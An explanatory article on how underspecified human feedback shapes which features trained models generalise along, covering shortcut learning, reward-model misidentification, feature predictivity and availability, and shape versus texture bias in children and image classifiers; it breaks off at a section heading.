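# How human feedback shapes the features a trained model generalises along

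## What does it mean for a model to generalise along a feature?

In machine learning, human feedback means the labels, judgements, corrections and instructions that people give a model to shape what it does. People can give feedback on only a limited number of cases, but the model has to produce outputs for all the others too. The cases with feedback usually fit several different rules.

A language model is shown sixteen short reviews. Eight praise a film and are labelled 1, and the other eight complain about a restaurant and are labelled 0. The labels could indicate whether the reviewer was pleased or whether the review is about a film, and the examples fit both rules perfectly. The model must then label a new review from a diner who loved the noodles, which should be 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified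 Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on tasks of this kind and found that the models mostly labelled reviews by sentiment.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can base its output on, such as shape, length or, here, sentiment and topic. A model *generalises along a feature* when it treats new cases that share the feature alike, whatever else differs. A model that generalises along sentiment gives the happy diner's review a 1, and presumably does the same for a review by the happy owner of a new lawnmower. The sixteen reviews are *underspecified data*, which is training data that two or more features explain equally well. The noodle review is a *disambiguating example*, a case on which the two candidate features give different answers. A negative film review would work equally well.

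Two further terms depend on what somebody wanted. The *core feature* is the one that the people who gave the training signal meant the model to use. A *shortcut feature* is correlated with the core feature in training, is easy to use, and fails when that correlation no longer holds. Inspecting the input can't show which feature is the shortcut, because that depends on the intended task. If the person with the sixteen reviews wanted a sentiment classifier, topic is the shortcut, but if she wanted to sort reviews by subject, sentiment is the shortcut and a model that labels the noodle review 1 has made a mistake.

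### Measuring which feature a model uses

Let h1 be the rule that returns 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. Let h2 be the rule that returns 1 for a film and 0 for a restaurant. Collect only reviews on which h1 and h2 disagree, run the model on them, and compute

share for h1 = (number of outputs that match h1) / (number of test reviews)

and likewise for h2. Si and colleagues call this quantity h-accuracy, a slightly misleading name, since neither rule is the correct one until somebody says what the task was. With two possible labels and two rules that always disagree, every output matches exactly one rule, so the two shares add to 1.

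The test sets held 1,200 examples on which the two features disagreed, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a 1 to 540 of 600 positive restaurant reviews and a 0 to 480 of 600 negative film reviews. Its labels match sentiment on 1,020 of the 1,200 examples, so the share for sentiment is 0.85 and the share for topic is 0.15.

The test set is split evenly between the two kinds of review so that a model that ignores its input isn't scored as preferring either feature. Suppose a broken model always outputs 1. It matches the sentiment rule on every positive restaurant review and the topic rule on every negative film review, so on a balanced set it scores 0.5 for each. On a set of 900 positive restaurant reviews and 300 negative film reviews, the same model would score 0.75 for sentiment without using sentiment.

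Even on a balanced set, a value of 0.5 may mean that the model mixes the two features, or that it ignores both and uses something else, such as the length of the review. The measure compares only two features chosen in advance, so it cannot identify any other feature the model uses.

### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the feature

Researchers usually test a trained model by counting its errors on a random part of the labelled data held back from training. When the data are underspecified, this test can't show which feature the model uses. The held-back reviews are still all either positive film reviews or negative restaurant reviews, so a model that uses sentiment and a model that uses topic both label every one correctly. Even a million more reviews of these two kinds would not distinguish the two models.

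*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could have used any of at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position (the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners). It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category. It had learned to go by position, which the first test did not reveal.

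*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes the general version of the argument. A training procedure looks for a predictor with low expected error on data from some distribution, then checks it on fresh data from the same distribution. Often many predictors pass, and the check doesn't distinguish between them, so which one training produces depends on choices that seem unimportant, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights. The paper recommends stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. A set of disambiguating examples is one such test. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines and measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training data that give different predictions outside it.

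Those results are several years old and mostly concern models far smaller than today's, but scale has not removed the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of OLMo3-32B, an openly released language model, saved at successive points in training. One test shows the model a few sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. The model answers 8 if it does the arithmetic and 4 if it continues the series. The copy saved after 2.17 trillion tokens (word pieces) of training text was right 81% of the time. Accuracy fell to 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens and returned to 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Performance on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout training, so anyone watching only those scores would have missed both jumps.

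In the same work, a copy that did not generalise along the surface pattern on one dataset often did so on another, though larger models were more consistent. So "the feature this model uses" is shorthand for a claim about a particular pair of features and a particular kind of data.

Disambiguating examples can go into the training data as well as the test. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree* (2026) does this with grammar. Most sentences fit both a rule about hierarchical structure and a rule about linear word order, while a few support only the structural rule. For each of four languages, the study builds two versions of a Wikipedia corpus with equal numbers of tokens, one without those few sentences and one with them swapped in. Since nothing else differs, any difference in how the resulting models generalise must come from the disambiguating sentences.

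### Forms of feedback

A class label is the simplest kind of feedback a person can give a model, but there are others. The table shows six of them applied to the reviews.

| Form | What the person supplies | Does it name a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | A "1" on a review | No |
| Preference label | A judgement that one of two outputs is better, say of two summaries of the review | No |
| Correction | A changed output: a 0 on the noodle review becomes a 1, or a bad summary becomes a better one | No |
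| Stated reason | "1, because the diner was pleased" | Yes, for one case |
| Similarity judgement | "The noodle review is more like the film rave than like the complaint about cold soup" | No, though it groups cases |
| Instruction | "Label these reviews by sentiment" | Yes, for every case |

Researchers divide this list in different ways. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) covers ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions, but not similarity judgements. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the division most relevant to features, separating feedback about single instances from feedback about features. Most feedback is about single instances, and the model has to infer the feature from it.

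Corrections are in a sense richer than labels, but Metz and colleagues train on them exactly as they train on comparisons. They define a correction as a change that improves the behaviour, and they treat the corrected version as the winner. If an editor shortens a summary, fixes its tone and removes an error, the comparison doesn't show which of the three changes mattered. A reason or an instruction does name the feature, but one has to test whether the model then uses it.

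### From feedback to behaviour

In the GPT-3 experiments, the sixteen examples were in the prompt, and the model's weights did not change. More often, developers use feedback for *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A language model trained on a large part of the web will continue a question with more web text. Fine-tuning it on questions paired with good answers makes it answer the question instead.

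Training on preference labels takes an intermediate step, because a judgement that one answer is better than another does not supply an answer to imitate. Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Finally, developers train the original language model to produce answers that score well. At this stage it is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much the policy can change to raise its score.

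The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(B)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 1 for A and 2 for B give B a probability of about 0.73, and so do scores of 101 and 102. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 for B gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

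The formula constrains the scores but not which features the reward model uses to compute them. If the clearer answer was also the longer one in every pair, a reward model can reduce the loss by scoring either clarity or length.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. A reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons of recorded attempts, labelled using a known true reward, and predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly. A policy trained on its scores fed the patient successfully in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In almost all the recorded attempts, the spoon had approached from in front of the face, so ranking them by how close the spoon was to the mouth gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how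 far back it was along the line towards the head. The reward model learned the second feature, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head.

### Undetermined features and unwanted features

The robot's training comparisons didn't settle which feature it would generalise along, because too few of them showed a spoon on the wrong side of the head. The labels didn't cause this, and it could have happened even if every one was correct. The resulting mistakes look similar to those that occur when the feedback itself pushes a model towards a bad feature, but they need a different repair.

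D'Amour and colleagues give a medical case of the second kind. A network that diagnosed skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctors' examination that the picture of the lesion might lack, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse on the training data and on any held-out sample of that data. The data did favour one feature, the ink, but it would be missing when the network had to examine lesions before a doctor did.

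Suppose the designers want a model to classify reviews by sentiment and have 1,000 labels. If sentiment and topic agree on every review, both rules match all 1,000 labels and the feature is undetermined. A modest number of well-labelled reviews on which the two rules disagree would help. But suppose the rules already disagree on 60 of the 1,000 reviews, and hurried annotators labelled 45 of those by topic and only 15 by sentiment. The sentiment rule then matches 955 labels and the topic rule matches 985, so a model trained to match the labels does better with topic. More such reviews from the same annotators would favour topic even more, so the designers have to change how people label.

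To tell which failure has occurred, D'Amour and colleagues suggest training the same model several times with different random seeds. If the copies score alike on ordinary tests but differ on stress tests, the data did not determine which feature the model would use. A defect shared by all the copies is much weaker evidence that the data did determine it. The copies may have learned the defect from slanted labels, or the architecture may make one of several equally good features the easiest to extract. The star-and-moon images did not favour position over shape, but the network used position anyway. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have relied on position. A feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) is separate from its availability (how easily a model can extract it).

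Counting matches, as with the 955 and the 985, is the more direct check, but it requires somebody to write both rules down. That is roughly possible for sentiment but not for "helpful" or "deserves to be contradicted", and commercial assistants learn many behaviours of that sort. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They argue that the training data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show exactly when, so the model ties it to incidental features of the prompt. They blame "imbalanced or underspecified" datasets, which roughly covers both failures. They could trace bad behaviour in Tülu 3 to particular training data because its developers have published the data. Anthropic has not published Haiku's, so an outsider can see that the model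 used the wrong feature in that exchange but can only guess which of the two failures caused this.

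## Which feature does a model use when several fit the training data?

A network trained on underspecified data usually relies on one candidate feature much more than on the others, as the star-and-moon network relied on position. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains such outcomes by how well each feature predicts the label (its predictivity) and how easily the network can extract it (its availability). The paper found that a network can rely on a highly available feature even when another feature is more predictive, so the problem is not limited to features that fit the training data equally well.

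The two quantities are hard to separate in ordinary data. In a photograph of a duck, the water often fills more of the picture than the duck does, and water also tends to appear with ducks. If a classifier relies on the water, either property could be the reason. Hermann and colleagues therefore made artificial data in which they could set each quantity separately.

### Data with known predictivity and availability

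Their generator produces each training case in five steps.

1. Pick a label y, either +1 or −1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Draw two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each comes from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on y × μ_s or y × μ_c, so positive cases tend to have positive values. In the main experiments the two numbers also have a correlation of 0.6 within each class.
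3. Multiply each number by an *amplification* factor α and place the result along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions.
4. If the experiment calls for *nesting*, pass a feature's vector through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network. The information survives, but a model has to undo the layers to recover it.
5. Add the two vectors. The sum is the input.

The centres μ determine predictivity, the probability that the sign of z matches the label. A centre of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a centre of 1.04 gives 0.85. Amplification doesn't change predictivity, because multiplying a number by 64 doesn't change its sign.

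To see which feature a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues run it on 900 probe cases, which form an even 30-by-30 grid over the two hidden numbers. On half of the probes the features point to different labels. Let a_s be the share of all 900 probes on which the network's label matches the sign of the shortcut, and a_c the share on which it matches the sign of the core feature. On this grid, their measure comes to

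reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. Then

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The second term is there because even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut as extra evidence. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the optimal rule calculated from the generator's settings gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. This rule follows the shortcut on about 16% of the probes where the two features conflict, so its reliance is about −0.67. A network that followed each feature on half of those probes would have a reliance of 0 and therefore a large shortcut bias, 0.67, even though it used the two features equally.

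### What the networks learned

In the main experiments, Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks, eight layers deep and 128 units wide, on 3,200 cases. They held the core feature's predictivity at 0.9, kept the shortcut's at or below that, and amplified the shortcut by up to 64 times as much as the core feature. They averaged ten runs for each setting. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive.

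Shortcut bias also rose as the network got deeper, with the ratio fixed at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85. Networks of linear units, which can only compute a weighted sum of their inputs however many layers they have, showed little bias. Replacing the linear units with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) or tanh units (which squash large values) produced a clear bias, even with a single hidden layer. As one would expect, when both features were equally amplified, networks favoured the one nested under fewer random layers.

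Hermann and colleagues then drew the same two hidden numbers as pictures. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape encoded one number. The circle carried the shortcut, and they made it up to five times as large as the square. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on these images. When both shapes predicted the label equally well, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even when it was the less predictive of the two. This may help explain why image classifiers so often rely on backgrounds, which tend to be larger than the object in front of them.

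For photographs, the researchers used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto land or water scenes. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Since predictivity didn't account for the drop, they concluded that the background was more available than the bird.

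That inference is weak on its own, because it uses "availability" as a name for whatever predictivity doesn't explain. The follow-up tests are better evidence, because the researchers said beforehand which properties should make a background available, and the results could have contradicted them. They enlarged the birds, cut patches out of the backgrounds or turned the backgrounds grey, and each change raised accuracy on the mismatched images.

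### The kernel account

The usual theoretical explanation for why amplification matters, even though it adds no information, uses the *neural tangent kernel*. For each pair of training cases, this measures how much a small training step on one case changes the network's output on the other. If a feature is strong in the input, cases that share it have a large effect on each other, and the network fits them quickly.

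The kernel can be split into directions, each of which is a pattern of outputs across the training cases. Every direction has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast training fits it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give the standard formula for a very wide network trained on squared error:

error left along direction i at time t = exp(−η λ_i t) × initial error along direction i

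Here η is the learning rate. The model learns directions with larger eigenvalues first. For example, when ηt reaches 1, less than 1% of the error remains along a direction with an eigenvalue of 5, while 37% remains along a direction with an eigenvalue of 1.

The formula covers only the order of learning. Given enough time, the error goes to zero in every direction, and the network fits all its training cases. Predicting how the network will treat a new case on which the features conflict requires a further argument.

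Hermann and colleagues analyse how much the function learned by a two-layer network changes when one of the features is rescaled. They prove that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of α × μ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ is the centre that sets its predictivity. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, their centres are 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The result gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The proof assumes that cases of the same class lie close together, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

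Lim and colleagues call the first of those assumptions risky, since real images of one class vary a lot. They drop it and analyse linear networks on clustered data, where most cases belong to clusters in which the shortcut matches the label. The directions towards these big clusters have the larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps a larger influence after training if cases vary within each cluster.

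This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' earlier proof that linear networks are unbiased, because the two groups vary different things. Hermann and colleagues change how strongly a feature appears in each input, while Lim and colleagues change how many training cases carry it, which is closer to predictivity. The trained network in their proof is the best linear fit to the data. Comparing it with an optimal linear classifier, as the 2023 measure of bias does, would remove much of the effect.

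In their 2026 paper, Lim and colleagues also tested the kernel account on real images. They defined the availability of a labelling as its alignment with the kernel's top directions and measured it in a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The shortcut labelling was more available than the true one on both Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

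That fits the theory, but the test is weaker than it sounds because the researchers derived the "shortcut labelling" from the trained network's own predictions. They took the network's majority prediction for each kind of test image, which on Waterbirds gave the rule "waterbird only if it is a waterbird on water". This rule matched about 83% of test predictions, against 82% for the true labels. On CelebA the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%.

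Two of their other results show limits of the availability measure. When they strengthened the correlation between the shortcut and the true label, the shortcut's measured availability also rose, so, unlike the artificial data, the measure doesn't separate availability from predictivity. They also shrank the birds and trained a network from scratch. Its final predictions followed the background more closely than the true labels, even though the background had the lower measured availability. Most of the training images showed landbirds, and the network had begun by calling everything a landbird, which was a third feature outside the planned comparison.

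### Shortcuts defined by errors

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, offer a competing account. They define a shortcut only in relation to another feature, using pairs of cases. Take the film and restaurant reviews again, and suppose that sentiment is the correct rule. Collect pairs that differ in topic but share a sentiment, and separately pairs that share a topic but differ in sentiment. For each collection compute

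S = (share of pairs the model labels alike) − (share of pairs whose true labels are alike)

Topic is a shortcut relative to sentiment if S is lower on the pairs that differ in topic than on the pairs that differ in sentiment. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two values. If a model uses only topic, it never gives matching labels to pairs that differ in topic, though it always should, so S is −1. It always gives matching labels to pairs that differ in sentiment, though it never should, so S is 1 and the shortcut bias is 1, the maximum.

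On this definition, a core feature has to match the true label in every case, so the core feature in the artificial data, which has a predictivity of 0.9, wouldn't qualify. Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut, and that any model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to the core feature. The second theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a model's own output counts as a feature under their rules, and if the model makes mistakes, that output will normally qualify as a shortcut. They say that a shortcut should be easy to learn, but their formula counts only errors, so it can identify a shortcut only by testing a trained model.

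Their more interesting objection is that the kernel formula assumes a fixed kernel, whereas in real networks the kernel changes during training. On a set of coloured handwritten digits, their network learned colour quickly and came to rely on the digits only later, so an early advantage for the available feature need not last.

To model the change, they treat training cases as players in a game. Each case pushes the network to strengthen either the group of units that detects the core feature or the group that detects the shortcut, and its payoff is the fall in its own loss. Under their assumptions, the shortcut ends up dominant if each update is computed from the whole training set, while the core feature does if updates are computed from small random batches. They assume from the start that the two groups exist and don't overlap.

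The experiments support this. When colour matched the label 90% of the time, shortcut bias fell as batches got smaller. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128. Colour is still correlated with the label in that test data, so the measured bias is better evidence than the accuracy. If the result holds beyond coloured digits, which feature a model uses depends partly on training settings such as batch size, as well as on the data and the architecture.

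### Extractable features in a fine-tuned language model

Researchers who study language models measure how easily they can read a feature out of a model before fine-tuning, then check whether the fine-tuned model uses it. They use this method because they can't amplify a feature such as sentiment by a factor of 64 in a sentence.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2, already an old and small model at the time, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They gave the model the openings of film reviews to continue. Using scores from a separate sentiment classifier, they rewarded positive text if the prompt contained a core feature and negative text otherwise. A shortcut feature usually accompanied the core feature. In one task, the core feature was a high rating at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the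 word "review" after the rating.

They measured extractability as *description length*. They trained a classifier to detect the feature and computed how many bits were needed to transmit the answers using the classifier. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, few bits are needed. The shortcut's description length divided by the core feature's is above 1 when the core feature is easier to extract.

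The training prompts contained both features or neither, except for a share p that contained only the shortcut. These disambiguating examples show that the shortcut alone should not trigger positive text. The table gives the value of p the policy needed to earn high reward on new shortcut-only prompts.

| Core feature | Shortcut feature | Ratio of description lengths | Share p needed |
|---|---|---|---|
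| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |
| "Film", not "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. The policy used the dash as the core feature without any disambiguating examples, but it needed half of the 24,576 training prompts to contradict the dash before it used the number of spaces as the core feature.

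Even that half may not have taught the policy to count spaces. A policy that always writes negative text earns full reward on prompts that contain only the shortcut. In the last task, with p at 50%, reward dropped sharply on prompts that contained both features, as would happen if the policy wrote negative text for every prompt. Prompts that contain only the core feature are a harder test because they never appeared in training. On these prompts, more disambiguating examples clearly helped in the rating task, but results in the other tasks were mixed. So the examples could teach a policy to stop using the shortcut without teaching it to use the core feature.

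Cruz and colleagues list further limits. They tested one pair of features at a time and discarded runs in which the policy failed on prompts with neither feature. The reward came from a sentiment classifier and a rule they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the reward model has itself learned the wrong feature from people's preferences.

### Does pretraining set availability?

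Description length depends on both the model and the text. A feature that is hard to extract from one pretrained model might be easy to extract from another, which suggests that earlier training largely determines how available a feature is during fine-tuning.

The most direct evidence that pretraining affects which feature a model uses comes from image classifiers. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on data in which 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. When the network started from random weights, it relied on colour, and the colour-based labelling was more available. A network trained on the same data but starting from ImageNet weights relied more on the animal, and the true labelling was more available throughout. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats. Pretraining doesn't always prevent a network from using irrelevant features, though. When Hermann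 and colleagues kept an ImageNet-trained network fixed and retrained only its last layer on Waterbirds, changes to the background still affected how well it classified the birds.

The best evidence for current language models comes from *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, October 2026). Mehri and Schütze take a relation that a model already knows, such as which continent a place is in, and give each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tune the model on statements set in a fictional novel, such as "the emblem of Italy shows the crab", which never mention continents. Many rules fit these examples, including memorising the label for each place. If the model then answers "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it has generalised along the continent feature.

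Before fine-tuning, they measured how *linearly readable* each relation was. They took the model's activations at the name of the place, compressed them to 16 numbers, and checked how well a linear classifier could predict the continent for places it had not been fitted on. They did this for 70 relations in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

Within each model, readability correlated with generalisation across relations at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers, the number of training subjects, how often the subjects appear in pretraining text, and how accurately the model could state the original facts. The last control matters because a model may reliably answer that Munich is in Europe and still fail to use the fact when it learns something new. Accuracy on the original facts also correlated with generalisation,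 at 0.63 to 0.74, but this fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for readability.

The mistakes fit the same explanation. For example, when a fine-tuned model gave Munich the label for Asia, the researchers checked whether Asia was among the linear classifier's top three guesses for Munich. The classifier's top three included the wrong answer for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The model's own top three answers before fine-tuning included the wrong answer for 11.5% of the errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

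Together these studies make a good case that pretraining does much to determine availability, and that researchers can sometimes measure availability before fine-tuning instead of inferring it from the result. Availability is not always stable, since the OLMo3 copies that switched from doing sums to continuing a series and back did so within a small stretch of pretraining. The 2026 language-model evidence is also correlational. Mehri and Schütze compared relations that already differed in readability. They did not make a relation more readable and check whether it then generalised better, or test which of two competing readable features the model would use.

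## Do people and vision models extend a concept along the same dimensions?

A child who hears a new noun has the same problem as a network with underspecified training data. If somebody holds up a wooden toy and calls it a dax, the word could cover things of the same shape, size or material. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested which of these people choose. According to Scientific American, a researcher showed the child the dax, then brought out seven other toys and asked whether each was a dax. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some had the same size but were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the dax in size and texture but not in shape.

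An experiment tested two- and three-year-olds and adults, according to a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding. The children mostly said yes to objects of the same shape, even when the size or surface differed, as a figure in a Macmillan psychology textbook shows. Psychologists call this preference the *shape bias*.

Children seem to acquire the tendency to go by shape. They begin to show it in this task only after they have learned some nouns, and it grows with age. Most of the first 300 nouns they learn group objects by shape, so a toddler's vocabulary is training data in which shape predicts the label well.

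What people are asked also matters. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues describe a control version of the task that uses the same objects but no name, and asks which things are "alike". How people extend a noun and what they find similar are separate measurements, and researchers who train models on human judgements mostly collect similarity judgements.

### Why three Dalmatians narrow a word

In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed a Bayesian account of how a learner could choose between rules that all fit. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h is a set of things that the word might cover, and each has a prior probability p(h). After n examples, the weight of a hypothesis is

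weight of h = p(h) × (1 / size of h)^n

if h covers all the examples, and zero if it misses any. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the new probabilities. This preference for smaller hypotheses is the *size principle*. If a word meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a coincidence, whereas if it meant "Dalmatian" they would be the only possible outcome.

Suppose there are ten equally common dog breeds, so "Dalmatian" has size 1 and "dog" has size 10. Suppose also that the learner expects new words to name whole kinds of animal, so it gives "dog" a prior of 0.95 and "Dalmatian" 0.05.

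| Dalmatians seen | Weight of "Dalmatian" | Weight of "dog" | Probability that the word covers a terrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0095 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.00095 | 0.02 |

Both hypotheses fit every example, so the learner can separate them only by assuming that somebody picked the examples from the things the word covers. If a child instead points at three dogs that happen to be Dalmatians, and her father says yes each time, both hypotheses predict his answers equally well, and the probability for the terrier stays at 0.95.

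Standard image classifiers are closer to the second situation. Their training loss measures how well they predict each picture's label and has no term for how the pictures were chosen. A classifier may still learn a narrow rule for other reasons, such as some features being easier to extract.

The size principle also applies to features. If three objects called a dax have the same shape but are red, green and blue, the smallest hypothesis that covers them is narrow in shape and wide in colour, so the learner generalises along shape. The account doesn't explain where the hypotheses come from. If 60, 30 and 50 are the hormone levels of three healthy patients, 47 is more likely than 80 to be another healthy level. If the same numbers illustrate a mathematical concept, 80 is the more likely example, because it's also a multiple of ten. The learner's background knowledge supplies the candidate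 features in each case.

Tenenbaum found that a model of this kind fitted people's answers in a number game well. But Peterson et al. (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, considered it far from settled whether the size principle is a general law of cognition.

### Shape and texture in image classifiers

Image classifiers of the late 2010s did not share the children's preference. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with disambiguating examples in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined photographs of objects from 16 categories with pictures of textures, using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. One of the 1,280 resulting images had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used only photographs and textures that all four of their networks classified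 correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" had recognised the cat in the original photograph. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on a category, following instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

The score is

shape bias = (answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

People scored 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

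With 16 possible answers, many responses match neither the shape nor the texture category, and the score leaves them out. For example, a hypothetical network that chooses the shape category 177 times, the texture category 623 times and another category 480 times would score 22.1%, with more than a third of its answers excluded. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

Texture alone is almost enough to classify ImageNet pictures, which is one reason for the texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show much shape. Its top five guesses still included the right category for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for a full ResNet-50. Texture was therefore highly predictive, and it may also have been more available than shape.

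The researchers then made surface appearance much less predictive of category by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A new ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The small-patch network, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, reached only 10.0% accuracy.

A network trained only on repainted pictures was less accurate on ordinary photographs, with a top-five accuracy of 82.6%. But a network trained on both kinds and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs reached 93.3%, slightly above the original, and was also better at locating objects. So a ResNet-50 could learn to use either feature, depending on the pictures it was trained on.

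### The same test in 2025 and 2026

Texture bias persists in models newer than those four networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) applies a cue-conflict test to a modified TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and finds that standard vision encoders still rely mostly on texture. Encoders trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. Children's shape bias similarly grows with their vocabulary, though the cause may be different. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also reports a shift towards shape, from training modelled on how children's vision develops.

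A single score may not be enough for models that take both pictures and text. The title of *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) indicates that these models extend a concept differently depending on whether the examples in the prompt are pictures or text.

More accurate vision models aren't necessarily more human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training, and stronger data augmentation and regularisation consistently lowered agreement with human perception, even though all of these usually raise accuracy. The study used people's ratings of distorted images, so it concerns perception more broadly, not the choice between shape and texture.

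The cue-conflict test has its own problems. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background and kept it only inside the object's silhouette. The models' scores rose, even though the shape was unchanged. Training on stylised pictures raised scores on the standard test about as much as this masking raised the scores of ordinary models. The jump from 22% to 81% may therefore have come more from learning to suppress texture than from learning to represent shape well. I wouldn't say the network learned nothing about shape, though, given how badly the small-patch network did on the repainted pictures.

 

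*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) identifies the opposite fault, that stylisation can carry over shape from the texture picture. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies of the object as the "texture", such as rows of bottles, and these pictures also contain the object's shape. An answer counted as texture may therefore depend on contours. People and networks classified the same images, so the difference in their behaviour is real, but the scores only roughly measure how much of it is about texture.

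### Turning similarity judgements into a loss

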